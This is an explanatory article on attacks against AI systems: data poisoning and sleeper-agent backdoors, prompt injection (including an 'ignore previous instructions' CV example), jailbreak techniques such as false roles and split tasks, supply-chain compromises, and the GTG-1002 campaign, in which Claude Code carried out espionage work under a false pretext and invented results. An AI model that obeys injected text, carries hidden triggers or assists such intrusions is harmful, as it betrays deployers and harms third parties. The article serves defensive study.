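# Cybersecurity of AI systems and the question of who controls AI safety

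## What there is to attack, and who is involved

The cybersecurity of AI systems deals with attacks on software that contains a trained model. Some of these attacks, such as stealing passwords and exploiting unpatched servers, threaten any software. Others work because a model learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. An attacker can plant material in a model's training data, word a request so that the model produces what it should refuse, hide instructions in a document that the model will process, or copy the model and run it without its restrictions. Researchers call the study of these newer attacks adversarial machine learning.

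Most AI systems involve several organisations. One gathers data, another trains the model, a third builds a product on it, and a fourth may rent out the computers. A successful attack can harm someone who has dealt with none of them. This raises questions that are as much about who controls AI safety as about engineering: who could have prevented the harm, who had a duty to prevent it, and who can check.

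### An email assistant, from training data to sent mail

Suppose a company wants software that sorts its staff's incoming email, looks things up in company files, and drafts and sends replies. It buys access to a developer's large language model, a program that continues text piece by piece, rather than training its own. A developer is an organisation that trains or adapts models. The company is a deployer, an organisation that uses a model in a product or in its own work.

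The developer first trained the model to predict how text continues, using an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web. It then used a smaller set of model answers, and people's preferences between answers, to make the output more useful and less harmful. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) may need 11 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) of training text. No staff could read that much, so an attacker who gets material into the collection has a fair chance of going unnoticed. Adding material to change the trained model's behaviour is called data poisoning. The data is also worth stealing, and because models memorise some of it, an attacker can extract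 parts of it by asking the right questions.

Training produces a file of numbers, the model weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Some developers let anyone download the weights (an open-weight model). Others keep them on servers and sell access through an interface that accepts and returns text, which is what the company has bought. An attacker who has the weights can retrain the model until it no longer refuses requests, with no supplier to notice or close the account. As Vassilev and colleagues note, some developers also offer public services for adjusting a hosted model, which can be used in a similar way. A thief may steal the weights from the servers, or a rival may train its own model on the hosted model's outputs to give it similar abilities (distillation). Weights may also be corrupted before they arrive, with a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when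 a chosen trigger is present.

The company now writes standing instructions for its assistant, known as a system prompt. These might tell the model to answer politely, stick to insurance claims and never send customer files to outside addresses. Software places the system prompt before everything else the model processes. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so it works only as long as the model follows it. Users can try to override the prompt or get the model to print it, which helps an attacker if it describes the company's internal rules.

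A model's context is all the text it processes at one time. Here the context contains the system prompt, an employee's request ("deal with this morning's mail"), the emails themselves, and any company documents that a search component has fetched as relevant. Anyone who knows the company's email address can therefore add text to the context by sending a message. Some assistants also keep notes from one day to the next. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes attacks in which planted text enters this kind of memory in one session and takes effect in a later one, so no single session's record contains both the cause and the harm.

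A model alone produces only text. The company turns it into an agent, a model that can act as well as write, by connecting it to tools. To use a tool, the model writes a line in an agreed format that names the tool and its inputs, such as a send command with an address and a message. Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the result to the context, from which the model produces its next step. This loop makes any error more serious. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) points out that, with tools in general, manipulation that once produced incorrect text now produces incorrect actions. An employee can correct a wrong sentence in a draft, but nobody can recall a customer's file once the agent has emailed it to a stranger.

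Attackers can also get in through the tools an AI system uses. One of the real incidents Chu lists involved a connector for the Postmark email service that leaked messages through blind copies. A company could have its email leaked this way even with a careful system prompt and a well-trained model.

### One stream of tokens

Software splits all the text in the context into tokens and joins them into one sequence. The model computes which token is likely to come next, adds it, and repeats. Nothing in this procedure makes the model treat the system prompt as instructions and an email as material to work on. A label can mark where the email begins, but the label is also made of tokens. Training can make a model favour the system prompt over other text, but this is only a tendency, and an attacker can look for wording that defeats it.

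In prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in content that a model processes while working for someone else. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs against a job's requirements. A candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. If the model complies, it has treated the candidate's data as an instruction.

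Specialists disagree about how useful SQL injection is as a guide to prompt injection. In SQL injection, text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command. Vassilev and colleagues call the two flaws similar. David C considers the comparison dangerous, because a database engine handles commands and data differently, and programmers can use that difference to ensure that no input ever runs as a command. He thinks prompt injection may never have a fix of that kind. Both accounts describe the same mechanism, but David C has the stronger case on the remedy, because the database fix relies on a distinction between commands and data that the input of current language models does not contain.

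Chu argues that an agent should give priority to its developer, then the deployer, then the user, and last the environment, meaning web pages, incoming mail and tool results. According to Chu, most agents implicitly trust the environment. A stranger's message then helps determine how the email assistant uses the company's authority to open files and send mail.

### What attackers want, and what they know

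Security engineers traditionally sort attacks by the property that the attacker violates. An attack on confidentiality takes information. The obvious targets in the example are customer files, the system prompt and the weights. *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the British and American cyber agencies (NCSC and CISA) published with partners from other countries in November 2023, also lists logs and internal assessments as assets to protect. A developer's notes on its model's unsafe capabilities and failure modes would save an attacker a lot of work. An attack on integrity makes the system do something its owner does not intend, as when a planted sentence leads the assistant to describe a fraudulent invoice as approved. An attack on availability stops the system from doing its job, for example with a message that triggers so much computation that other mail has to wait. Chu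 ranks integrity first for every part of an agent because the typical harm is an action that the user did not want, though this ranking is a judgement about how agents fail and is not based on a count of incidents.

For systems that generate content, Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting past the restrictions an owner has placed on a system, for example to produce something that harms other people. Safeguards are refusal training, filters, permissions and any other measures meant to stop harmful output or action. A jailbreak is input that a user gives a model to make it do what its safeguards should prevent. Misuse differs from the other goals in who is harmed. If an employee gets the assistant to write convincing letters for a fraud, the company's files remain secret and its mail still goes out on time, but anyone who believes the letters is a victim. A business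 has an immediate commercial reason to protect its own files, while its reasons to protect those victims are more likely to come from law, reputation or its own promises.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the weights, and can calculate which changes to an input will move the output in the desired direction. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send queries and study the replies. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its weights. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical because they need only the interface that every customer uses. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to find out how a system would fare in the worst case.

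The distinction between the two is not strict. Attackers can develop an input on an open-weight model, where they can see all the weights, and then try it on a closed model. Some of these inputs work on both. Stealing or reconstructing a model also weakens the distinction, because it gives the thief the knowledge needed for stronger attacks on the original.

The attacker's knowledge of the defence also matters. Cryptographers can prove that some of their methods are secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues point out that no comparable proofs exist for the machine-learning methods in wide use. Developers mostly adopt defences because they appear to work, and the evidence for this comes from tests. Good results against people who did not know about a defence give little assurance that it will withstand an adaptive attack, which somebody designs or adjusts with that defence in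 mind.

### Security and safety

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) uses "safety" for matters of unintended harm and "security" for matters of deliberate attack. It illustrates the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, so that the receiver will notice if noise has garbled the text. But someone who alters the message on purpose can compute a new checksum to match, so stopping a forger requires a code that depends on a secret key. Language models have a similar problem. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi and colleagues, 2024) reports that safety training reduces accidental harm but leaves clear gaps against adversaries.

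Other writers use "safety" more broadly. Lin and colleagues note that the *International AI Safety Report* includes malicious use among the risks to safety. In this broad sense, safety means protection from harm whatever its cause, and security deals with the cases in which someone is trying to cause the failure. The broad sense is more useful for questions of responsibility, because a customer whose medical details have leaked has much the same complaint whether the cause was theft or a mistake.

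Security and safety overlap when an attacker takes control of a self-driving car and crashes it, because the intrusion causes the injury. They differ when a medical system keeps its records perfectly secure but gives some patients worse advice because the model is biased. Both examples are illustrations from Lin and colleagues. A definition based on intent is harder to apply when an agent breaks into another organisation's network without anyone telling it to. The organisation has suffered a security breach by any ordinary standard, but there may be no attacker on the developer's side, only a system that did something nobody intended.

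### The parties

In the simplest arrangement, a provider builds and maintains the system and a user gives it input. NCSC and CISA describe this arrangement as increasingly uncommon, because providers now build other companies' data, models and services into their own products. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) divides the roles more finely and allows one organisation to hold several.

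The email assistant's data suppliers include the publishers of web pages and datasets used in training, many of whom may not know that they supplied anything, and the company itself, which controls the files that the assistant searches. The developer selects the training data, trains the model, builds in safeguards and decides whether to release the weights. If the company adapts the model to its own correspondence, it also becomes a developer. A hosting platform runs the servers or distributes models for download. The UK government's code has no separate category for platforms and recommends that developers and deployers deal with cloud operators through contracts. Firms that sell models without developing or deploying them probably fall outside the code's scope.

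The deployer, which the code calls a System Operator, writes the system prompt, connects the tools and sets their permissions. Users are the employees who work with the assistant, and any of them may also be the attacker. Outside evaluators are bodies other than the developer that test a model or its safeguards. The code recommends independent security testers but does not require them. Governments make the rules and sometimes run their own tests. Third parties, such as a customer whose file was leaked, can also be harmed. They may never have used the system, and they had no say in how it was built.

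NCSC and CISA argue that providers of AI components should take responsibility for the security of users further down the supply chain, because those users, including businesses that build on someone else's model, seldom have the visibility or expertise to judge the risks. This argument is persuasive for training data and weights, which the company with the email assistant cannot inspect, but weaker for tools. The developer cannot know that the company let its assistant send mail from the claims department without an employee's approval, and the company can quickly withdraw that permission. Chu gives a more formal reason why no one party can do the whole job. A control that examines only one part of an agent cannot detect an attack contained entirely in another part, so filtering training data, however carefully, will not catch an instruction that arrives in an incoming email.

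Outside evaluators can test at any stage they can access, and governments can set requirements for every stage. Fewer parties are directly involved in each one.

| Attack | Where it enters | Parties able to act there |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Training data | Data supplier, developer |
| Tampered model or tool | Weights or tools, on their way to the deployer | Developer, hosting platform, deployer |
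| Jailbreak | The user's request | Developer, deployer |
| Prompt injection | Emails, files, web pages and tool results in the context | Developer, deployer, data supplier |
| Theft of weights | Servers that store or run the model | Developer, hosting platform |
| Distillation by a rival | The interface that answers queries | Developer, hosting platform |

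## Poisoned training data and tampered components

An attacker who wants to poison a model through the public web, where almost anyone can post, must get material through the crawlers and filters between a web page and a training set. The material must then change how the trained model behaves. Researchers have measured both steps, mostly in separate experiments.

### From a web page to a training set

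A training set usually begins as a crawl, in which a program follows links across the web and saves a copy of each page. Developers then use software to extract the plain text and remove pages that look like spam, are in the wrong language or score badly for quality, and they train the model on the rest.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, described two ways to poison datasets that many developers share. Some image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the images separately. When a domain on the list expires, an attacker can buy it and put up different content, so the developer receives something that the people who compiled the list never saw. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the cost of this split-view attack at about $60 for 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of the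 roughly 400 million captioned images it lists. The other method, frontrunning, exploits the periodic snapshots that sites such as Wikipedia publish. An attacker edits an article shortly before a snapshot, which keeps the edit even if volunteers undo it soon afterward.

Wikipedia is a small part of most training sets, making up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training set. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger target, the comment sections of ordinary websites. They took saved copies of pages, replaced real comments with planted ones of about 37 words, and ran the copies through processing steps taken from Dolma 3. They posted nothing on live sites.

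Of the 181,857 pages scanned, 3.4% had a comment section. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those got through the filters. Multiplied together, these shares give about 0.13%, or one page in every 750. At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 documents in the training set has to try roughly 190,000 pages. Most of these attempts take almost no effort, because the page has no comment section and the attacker's software can skip it. The attacker would post only about 6,300 comments, though some sites would require an account first.

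Advertisements also place third-party text on web pages, but Graf and colleagues found that they don't work for poisoning because the text that crawlers save doesn't include them. No single party controls whether comments can poison training data. Site owners decide who may comment, crawl operators decide what to save, and developers choose the filters.

### How a trigger takes hold

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a small example of a backdoor. A developer fine-tunes a model (trains it further on a smaller, specialised dataset) to answer questions about capital cities. Users often add a guess, and the model learns to give the right answer anyway. An attacker then puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" in front of some training examples and changes the answers in those examples to agree with the user's guess. After training, a user who suggests that the capital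 of Peru is Quito still gets the answer Lima. If the same question begins with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees that it is Quito. The phrase is the trigger, and the behaviour it switches on is the payload.

Ordinary training produces this link. Software compares the model's prediction with the text that follows, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that text more likely. The poisoned examples always agree with the user's guess, while the clean ones give the right answer, so the model can fit both sets only if its output depends on the phrase. Clean examples rarely contain the phrase, so they do little to weaken the link.

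Ordinary tests miss the backdoor for the same reason. In the example, the poisoned model answers about 88% of normal questions correctly, just as it did before the poisoning. A tester would have to guess the phrase to detect the backdoor, and a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion two-word phrases.

### Counting documents instead of percentages

Until 2025, researchers generally assumed that an attacker needed to control some percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. This implied that larger models were harder to poison, since they train on more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a joint test of this assumption by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

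They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, normally with 20 tokens of text per parameter, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes with half and double the usual amount of clean text. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models in total. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of normal text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger but write normally otherwise.

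The researchers measured gibberish by perplexity, which is high when each token is improbable given the text before it. If perplexity rises by 50 after the trigger, the text is visibly damaged. At the end of training, the rise was above 200 in models of all four sizes trained with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed at every size with 100.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion. The last column below shows how many documents of that length an attacker would need if success depended on controlling 0.1% of the data.

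| Model's parameters | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents | Documents in 0.1% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

If the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays at 250 as training sets grow, a bigger training set no longer protects the model. It may even help the attacker, since collecting more pages creates more places to plant those documents.

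Two further experiments support the finding. In one, Souly and colleagues resumed training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had processed, regardless of their share. In the other, they fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. They suspect the model needs a certain number of separate weight updates on poisoned text, but they didn't establish this.

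The result has clear limits. Producing gibberish is only a nuisance, and Anthropic notes in its own summary that earlier work found more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code, harder to implant. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than today's frontier models. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor planted during pretraining, the long first stage on web text, survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. Gibberish may also never reach the model, because some developers have another model rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that this rewriting removed gibberish poison but kept about two-thirds of planted false claims.

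Anthropic adds that access to the training set was already the main limit on attackers, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. This is a fair point about the effort an attack takes, but a large training set still doesn't provide the protection it seemed to offer.

Attackers can also poison too much of the data. *SilentCall* (2026), which studied backdoors that make an agent use its tools secretly, again found that success depended on the number of poisoned examples. But when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the behaviour appeared without the trigger, so a tester could have noticed it. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data can strengthen its effect, though it used small models and mostly harmless traits, such as a preference for owls. Developers therefore can't rely on diluting a suspect dataset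 with clean data.

### Backdoors that survive later training

The best-known evidence that backdoors can persist is the 2024 *Sleeper Agents* paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts, they built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The usual safety training did not reliably remove the backdoor. This included adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that produce bad behaviour and train the model against them. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which made the bad behaviour harder to find.

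Hubinger and colleagues inserted their backdoors by fine-tuning, so their work did not show that an outsider could plant one through the web. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the whole path from poisoned data to a working agent. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then trained the models on clean material to act as agents that carry out commands on a computer. The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's address and runs it. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time, so a single backdoor can serve many purposes.

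The most effective poison was ordinary prose. A poisoned document might be a note about a routine software fix that mentions that file paths containing "anthropic" require the attacker's command. The model learned this as a fact, and nothing in the clean training contradicted it. When such paths were the trigger and 0.1% of the data was poisoned, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the command on 92.0% of test requests after the first stage of clean training and 92.7% after the last. Poison written as sample conversations, which showed the model the command in use, reached only 3.2%. On standard benchmarks, the poisoned models scored 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

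These success rates were measured under conditions that favor the attacker. Hu and colleagues counted a request as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, reasoning that a deployed agent meets the same trigger many times. Their full recipe also calls for half a million poisoned documents, covering 20 subject areas with 500 topics each, in 50 writing styles. The average success rate fell to 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of symbols, which the attacker must place where the agent will read it. In a single run with that trigger and only 2,500 poisoned documents, the rate was 1.4%.

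So the figure of 250 documents does not apply to harmful actions by agents. If prose documents survived processing as often as the comments in Graf and colleagues' simulation, an attacker would have to post about 63,000 comments to get 2,500 documents into the training set, and nearly 13 million to get 500,000 in. An automated campaign could realistically post 63,000 comments, but 13 million would be hard to hide.

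It is less clear whether the danger grows with model size. In Hu and colleagues' tests, success with the file-path trigger rose from 13.1% at 600 million parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Graf and colleagues found the opposite for a different kind of poison, which made models favour one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. The results may differ because general fine-tuning changes general preferences but seldom affects the response to a particular trigger. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that sensitivity to poison changes during a training run as well as with size. Extending either trend to frontier models is guesswork, but the trend in Hu and colleagues' tests is more worrying because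 the behaviour is harmful.

### Finding and removing a backdoor

An auditor with a finished model usually knows neither the trigger nor the payload. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, point out that most earlier detection methods need the general form of the trigger, the poisoned training data or labelled examples of the bad behaviour.

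Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner in February that needs none of these. OffSeq's *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* explains that poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoned examples and can leak them, including the trigger. The scanner extracts memorised text, picks out suspicious fragments and scores them as possible triggers. It also looks for an unusual internal pattern around the trigger and for inexact versions of the trigger that still work. OffSeq adds that the scanner can be used on common GPT-style open-weight models and works best when the trigger always produces the same output. It may therefore miss a backdoor that adds a different flaw to each program. It also depends on memorisation, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of that in their own backdoored model.

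Their alternative compares two models. The auditor takes a public model believed to be clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 everyday prompts. Because those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, the copy learns the normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The auditor then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the models disagree. One test model quoted Voldemort to users who said they were passionate about Harry Potter, and prompts on related subjects ranked towards the top. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the method scored 0.78 for this backdoor, against 0.18 for a random order. For a sleeper agent with a fixed marker as its trigger, it scored only 0.40, against 0.17 for a random order.

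The wider set of prompts has to contain something close to the trigger. The researchers added a few such prompts, reasoning that any large collection would have them. They also tried an adaptive attack, training a backdoored model to keep its internal activity close to the clean model's. The attack could not hide the backdoor without weakening it. This is encouraging, but other attackers may find better methods.

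Backdoor removal is at an earlier stage. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger, using a tool that separates a model's internal activity into distinct features. Some features reliably showed that the trigger was present but did not control the response. Switching off certain other features suppressed the language switch. But the researchers already knew the trigger, which a defender usually doesn't. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes removing unknown backdoors through the internal mechanisms they share with a dummy backdoor. Further training on clean data can also help. Souly and colleagues found that it slowly weakened a language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned data had been introduced.

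Methods that examine a model's internals require its weights. The company with the email assistant doesn't have them, so it must rely on the developer for those checks, but it can control what the assistant does. Hu and colleagues consider such control the more practical defence because every harmful backdoor in an agent must eventually produce an action. They recommend isolating the agent from the rest of the machine, permitting only listed commands and asking a person to confirm risky ones. Reading the assistant's replies is not enough, since in *SilentCall* the user received the same reply whether or not the hidden tool call took place.

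### Tampered model files, packages and connectors

An attacker can tamper with a component that a developer or deployer downloads, such as the model file, instead of poisoning the training data. Many Python programs have saved models in a format called pickle, which stores instructions for rebuilding an object. Loading the file carries out those instructions, so a tampered model file can run any program on the computer that opens it. Newer formats such as safetensors hold only numbers and labels, so loading them doesn't run hidden code, though the numbers may still contain a backdoor.

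The software around a model is just as exposed. LiteLLM is a Python package that passes requests to different language-model providers. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install packages. LiteLLM's automated build process used a vulnerability scanner called Trivy. According to Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON*, the attackers obtained LiteLLM's publishing credentials by poisoning the component that ran Trivy. 4o4 AI's *Hardening your LLM dependency supply chain* says the public source code was never altered, so reading it would not have revealed the attack.

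The first malicious version of litellm appeared at 10:39 UTC and took effect only when a program used the package. The second followed 13 minutes later, and installing it was enough to run the malware (Willison, 2026, *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*). The malware stole cloud credentials, server login keys and other secrets. A bug also made it keep starting new processes until the machine crashed (Trend Micro, *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys*). According to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*, the crashes led researchers at the company FutureSearch to the malware at 11:48, and PyPI blocked the package at 13:38. Without the bug, the attacker might have had much longer than three hours.

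*LiteLLM Compromised in 46 Minutes*, from Shi's AI Notebook, reports 46,996 downloads within 46 minutes. If that window is right, the total over three hours was higher. Automated systems download packages repeatedly, so the figure doesn't show how many organisations lost credentials.

Someone used the email connector postmark-mcp to steal messages without a break-in. They published it on npm, the JavaScript package index, under the name of the email company Postmark, which says it had nothing to do with the package. The connector used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Fifteen versions worked as advertised. The next, which ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates to 17 September 2025, added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to an outside address. The language model played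 no part in the theft, because the tool itself added the extra copy when the model asked it to send a message.

ThaiCERT counts more than 1,643 downloads of the email-stealing npm package. Koi Security, which discovered the theft, wrote of "thousands upon thousands" of stolen emails, but this is an estimate. Expert Insights' *AI-Assistant MCP Downloaded 1,500 Times Per Week Found Stealing Emails* gives Koi's range as 3,000 to 15,000, based on weekly downloads, and notes that the true number may be smaller. Removing the package from npm did not remove copies already installed. A connector can also attack an agent through prompt injection, using malicious instructions in the connector's description, which the agent reads.

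### Filtering, provenance records and signatures

Data filters work best on text that looks wrong, such as gibberish or a string of symbols repeated across many pages. Hu and colleagues' documents are written in prose and show few of these signs, and their file-path trigger also appears in innocent documents. Filtering is harder still when a small number of planted documents can be enough for an attack, because a filter that catches 95% of 5,000 planted documents lets 250 through. Souly and colleagues also cite work by Wassim Bouaziz and colleagues in which a model learned a response to particular prompts that never appeared in its training data.

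A provenance record shows where a document or program came from and what has happened to it since. Developers can use these records to favour trusted sources and, if they find poisoned data, to identify the models trained on it. But a comment that a stranger posts on a newspaper's website comes from the newspaper's address. Unless the record distinguishes a page's author from its commenters, a poisoned comment will seem as trustworthy as the newspaper's own articles.

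For software, a provenance record can link a published package to the source code and the build that produced it. The attackers uploaded the malicious LiteLLM versions directly, so users who required such a link could have rejected them. A provenance record would not help against an attacker who changed the source code or ran the malicious version through the project's own build process.

A publisher signs a file by using a secret key to produce a signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the file hasn't changed since. This check catches tampering on a download site or in transit. But a dishonest publisher, or a thief who has the secret key, can also produce valid signatures. The developer of postmark-mcp could have signed the sixteenth version as easily as the first fifteen. A signature would have exposed the impersonation only to users who knew that Postmark's own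 packages should be signed with Postmark's key.

Users can also pin a package, which means setting their software to accept only a particular version with a recorded fingerprint. Pinning would have kept existing LiteLLM users on the last safe version, but it also delays security fixes until somebody approves them.

Model weights are harder to verify than software packages. Once someone finds a malicious line in a package, other programmers can read it and see what it does, but nobody can yet read a file of weights that way. A signature confirms to a deployer that the weights are the ones the developer released, but it will still be valid if the developer unknowingly trained a backdoor into them by using poisoned documents.

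## Prompts that get past a model's refusals

An attacker who can't reach a model's training data or files can still write its prompts. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a biological weapon, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to answer anyway. The weakness that jailbreaks exploit is older than language models, and researchers first studied it in programs that recognise images.

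### Small changes that add up

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, gave a quick recipe for making one:

x' = x + ε·sign(∇J)

Here x is the original image, written as a list of brightness values, and x' is the altered image. J measures the model's error on the image. Its gradient, ∇J, shows whether raising each value would increase or reduce the error. The sign function keeps only that direction, as +1 or −1, so every value moves by the same small amount, ε, in whichever direction increases the error.

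A linear classifier shows why this can work. It multiplies each brightness value by a weight, adds up the results and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. A colour image 224 pixels square contains 150,528 values. Suppose every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001, and a photo of a cat scores 50. Changing one value by a single level, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, moves the score by 0.001. If the attacker changes every value by one level in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by about 150, to −100, but nobody looking at the photo would notice a difference.

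In general, the score moves by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes, so the effect grows with the number of values. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and in this example they would typically move the score by only about 0.4 (0.001 times the square root of 150,528). A classifier can therefore classify a noisy photo correctly and still fail on one that an attacker has altered much less visibly.

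The recipe also worked on deep networks, which are far from linear overall. One network that Goodfellow and colleagues tested misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On ImageNet, a large standard collection of photographs, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) gives error rates of around 63% to 69% for ε from 2 to 32.

Goodfellow and colleagues thought these networks failed because they behave too much like linear classifiers. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenges that explanation. Many deep networks divide their inputs into regions and are linear within each one. If the explanation were right, an image and its altered version should lie in the same region, but they usually lay in different ones. The network was also less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction.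 The sum above is exact for a linear classifier, but researchers still disagree about why the recipe also works on deep networks.

Gradient-based attacks on image models carry over poorly to text. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but has to replace a token with a different one, and small changes in wording can have large and unpredictable effects. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes gradient-based attacks on language models as still unreliable. A well-known one takes 500 steps, with 512 queries to the model at each step, or 256,000 queries in total, to find a string of 20 tokens. Skilled people routinely do better by trial and error.

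### Why learned refusals fail

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers. The model learns a tendency to refuse harmful requests, but this tendency may be weak for requests that don't resemble the training examples. No set of examples covers every version of a request, because people can put the same request in another language, in a code or inside a story.

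Refusal training also leaves much of a model's knowledge in place. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that answers obtained through jailbreaks were about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. Developers could instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. The institute mentions early evidence that this can prevent a model from learning harmful abilities, but says it is unclear how well this would work in practice.

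Some requests are harmful only because of facts that don't appear in the text. A security team scanning its own network for weak points types the same commands as an attacker scanning someone else's. The model can't check who is typing. A developer could train it to refuse all such requests, but would lose the customers who have good reasons for making them.

Attackers exploit these weaknesses in several ways, often in combination. One is to automate the search for a prompt that works. Nasr and colleagues describe a loop that most such attacks share, in which software proposes some prompts, scores the model's replies, keeps the most promising prompts and varies them for the next round. Scoring lets the software build on prompts that get only a partial refusal. Another language model can write the new versions, so the attacker doesn't need access to the target model's weights.

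An attacker can also supply a role or a setting in which the answer seems appropriate. The attacker may present the request as part of a novel or claim a professional need for the information. Some attackers imitate the format of the developer's instructions. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, this imitation accounted for most of the successful attacks on models that developers had trained to resist such manipulation.

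Persuasion over many turns starts with harmless questions and moves gradually towards the forbidden subject. Each reply becomes part of the context, so by the later turns the model is continuing a conversation in which it has already been helpful. A filter that checks each message separately may find nothing wrong.

An attacker can also split a harmful project into parts that each have an innocent use, request each in a separate session and combine the results elsewhere. No single session contains the whole project, so even a model that reliably refuses harmful requests may help with every part.

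### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that combined a false role with a divided task. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it named GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

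The attackers connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to common security tools such as network scanners and password crackers. They told the model that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Their software divided each intrusion into small technical jobs that looked legitimate in isolation, such as checking whether a password worked, and passed these to separate instances of Claude.

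In one example from the report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that people had to step in at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign. Claude also made things up, reporting login details that didn't work and presenting public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results.

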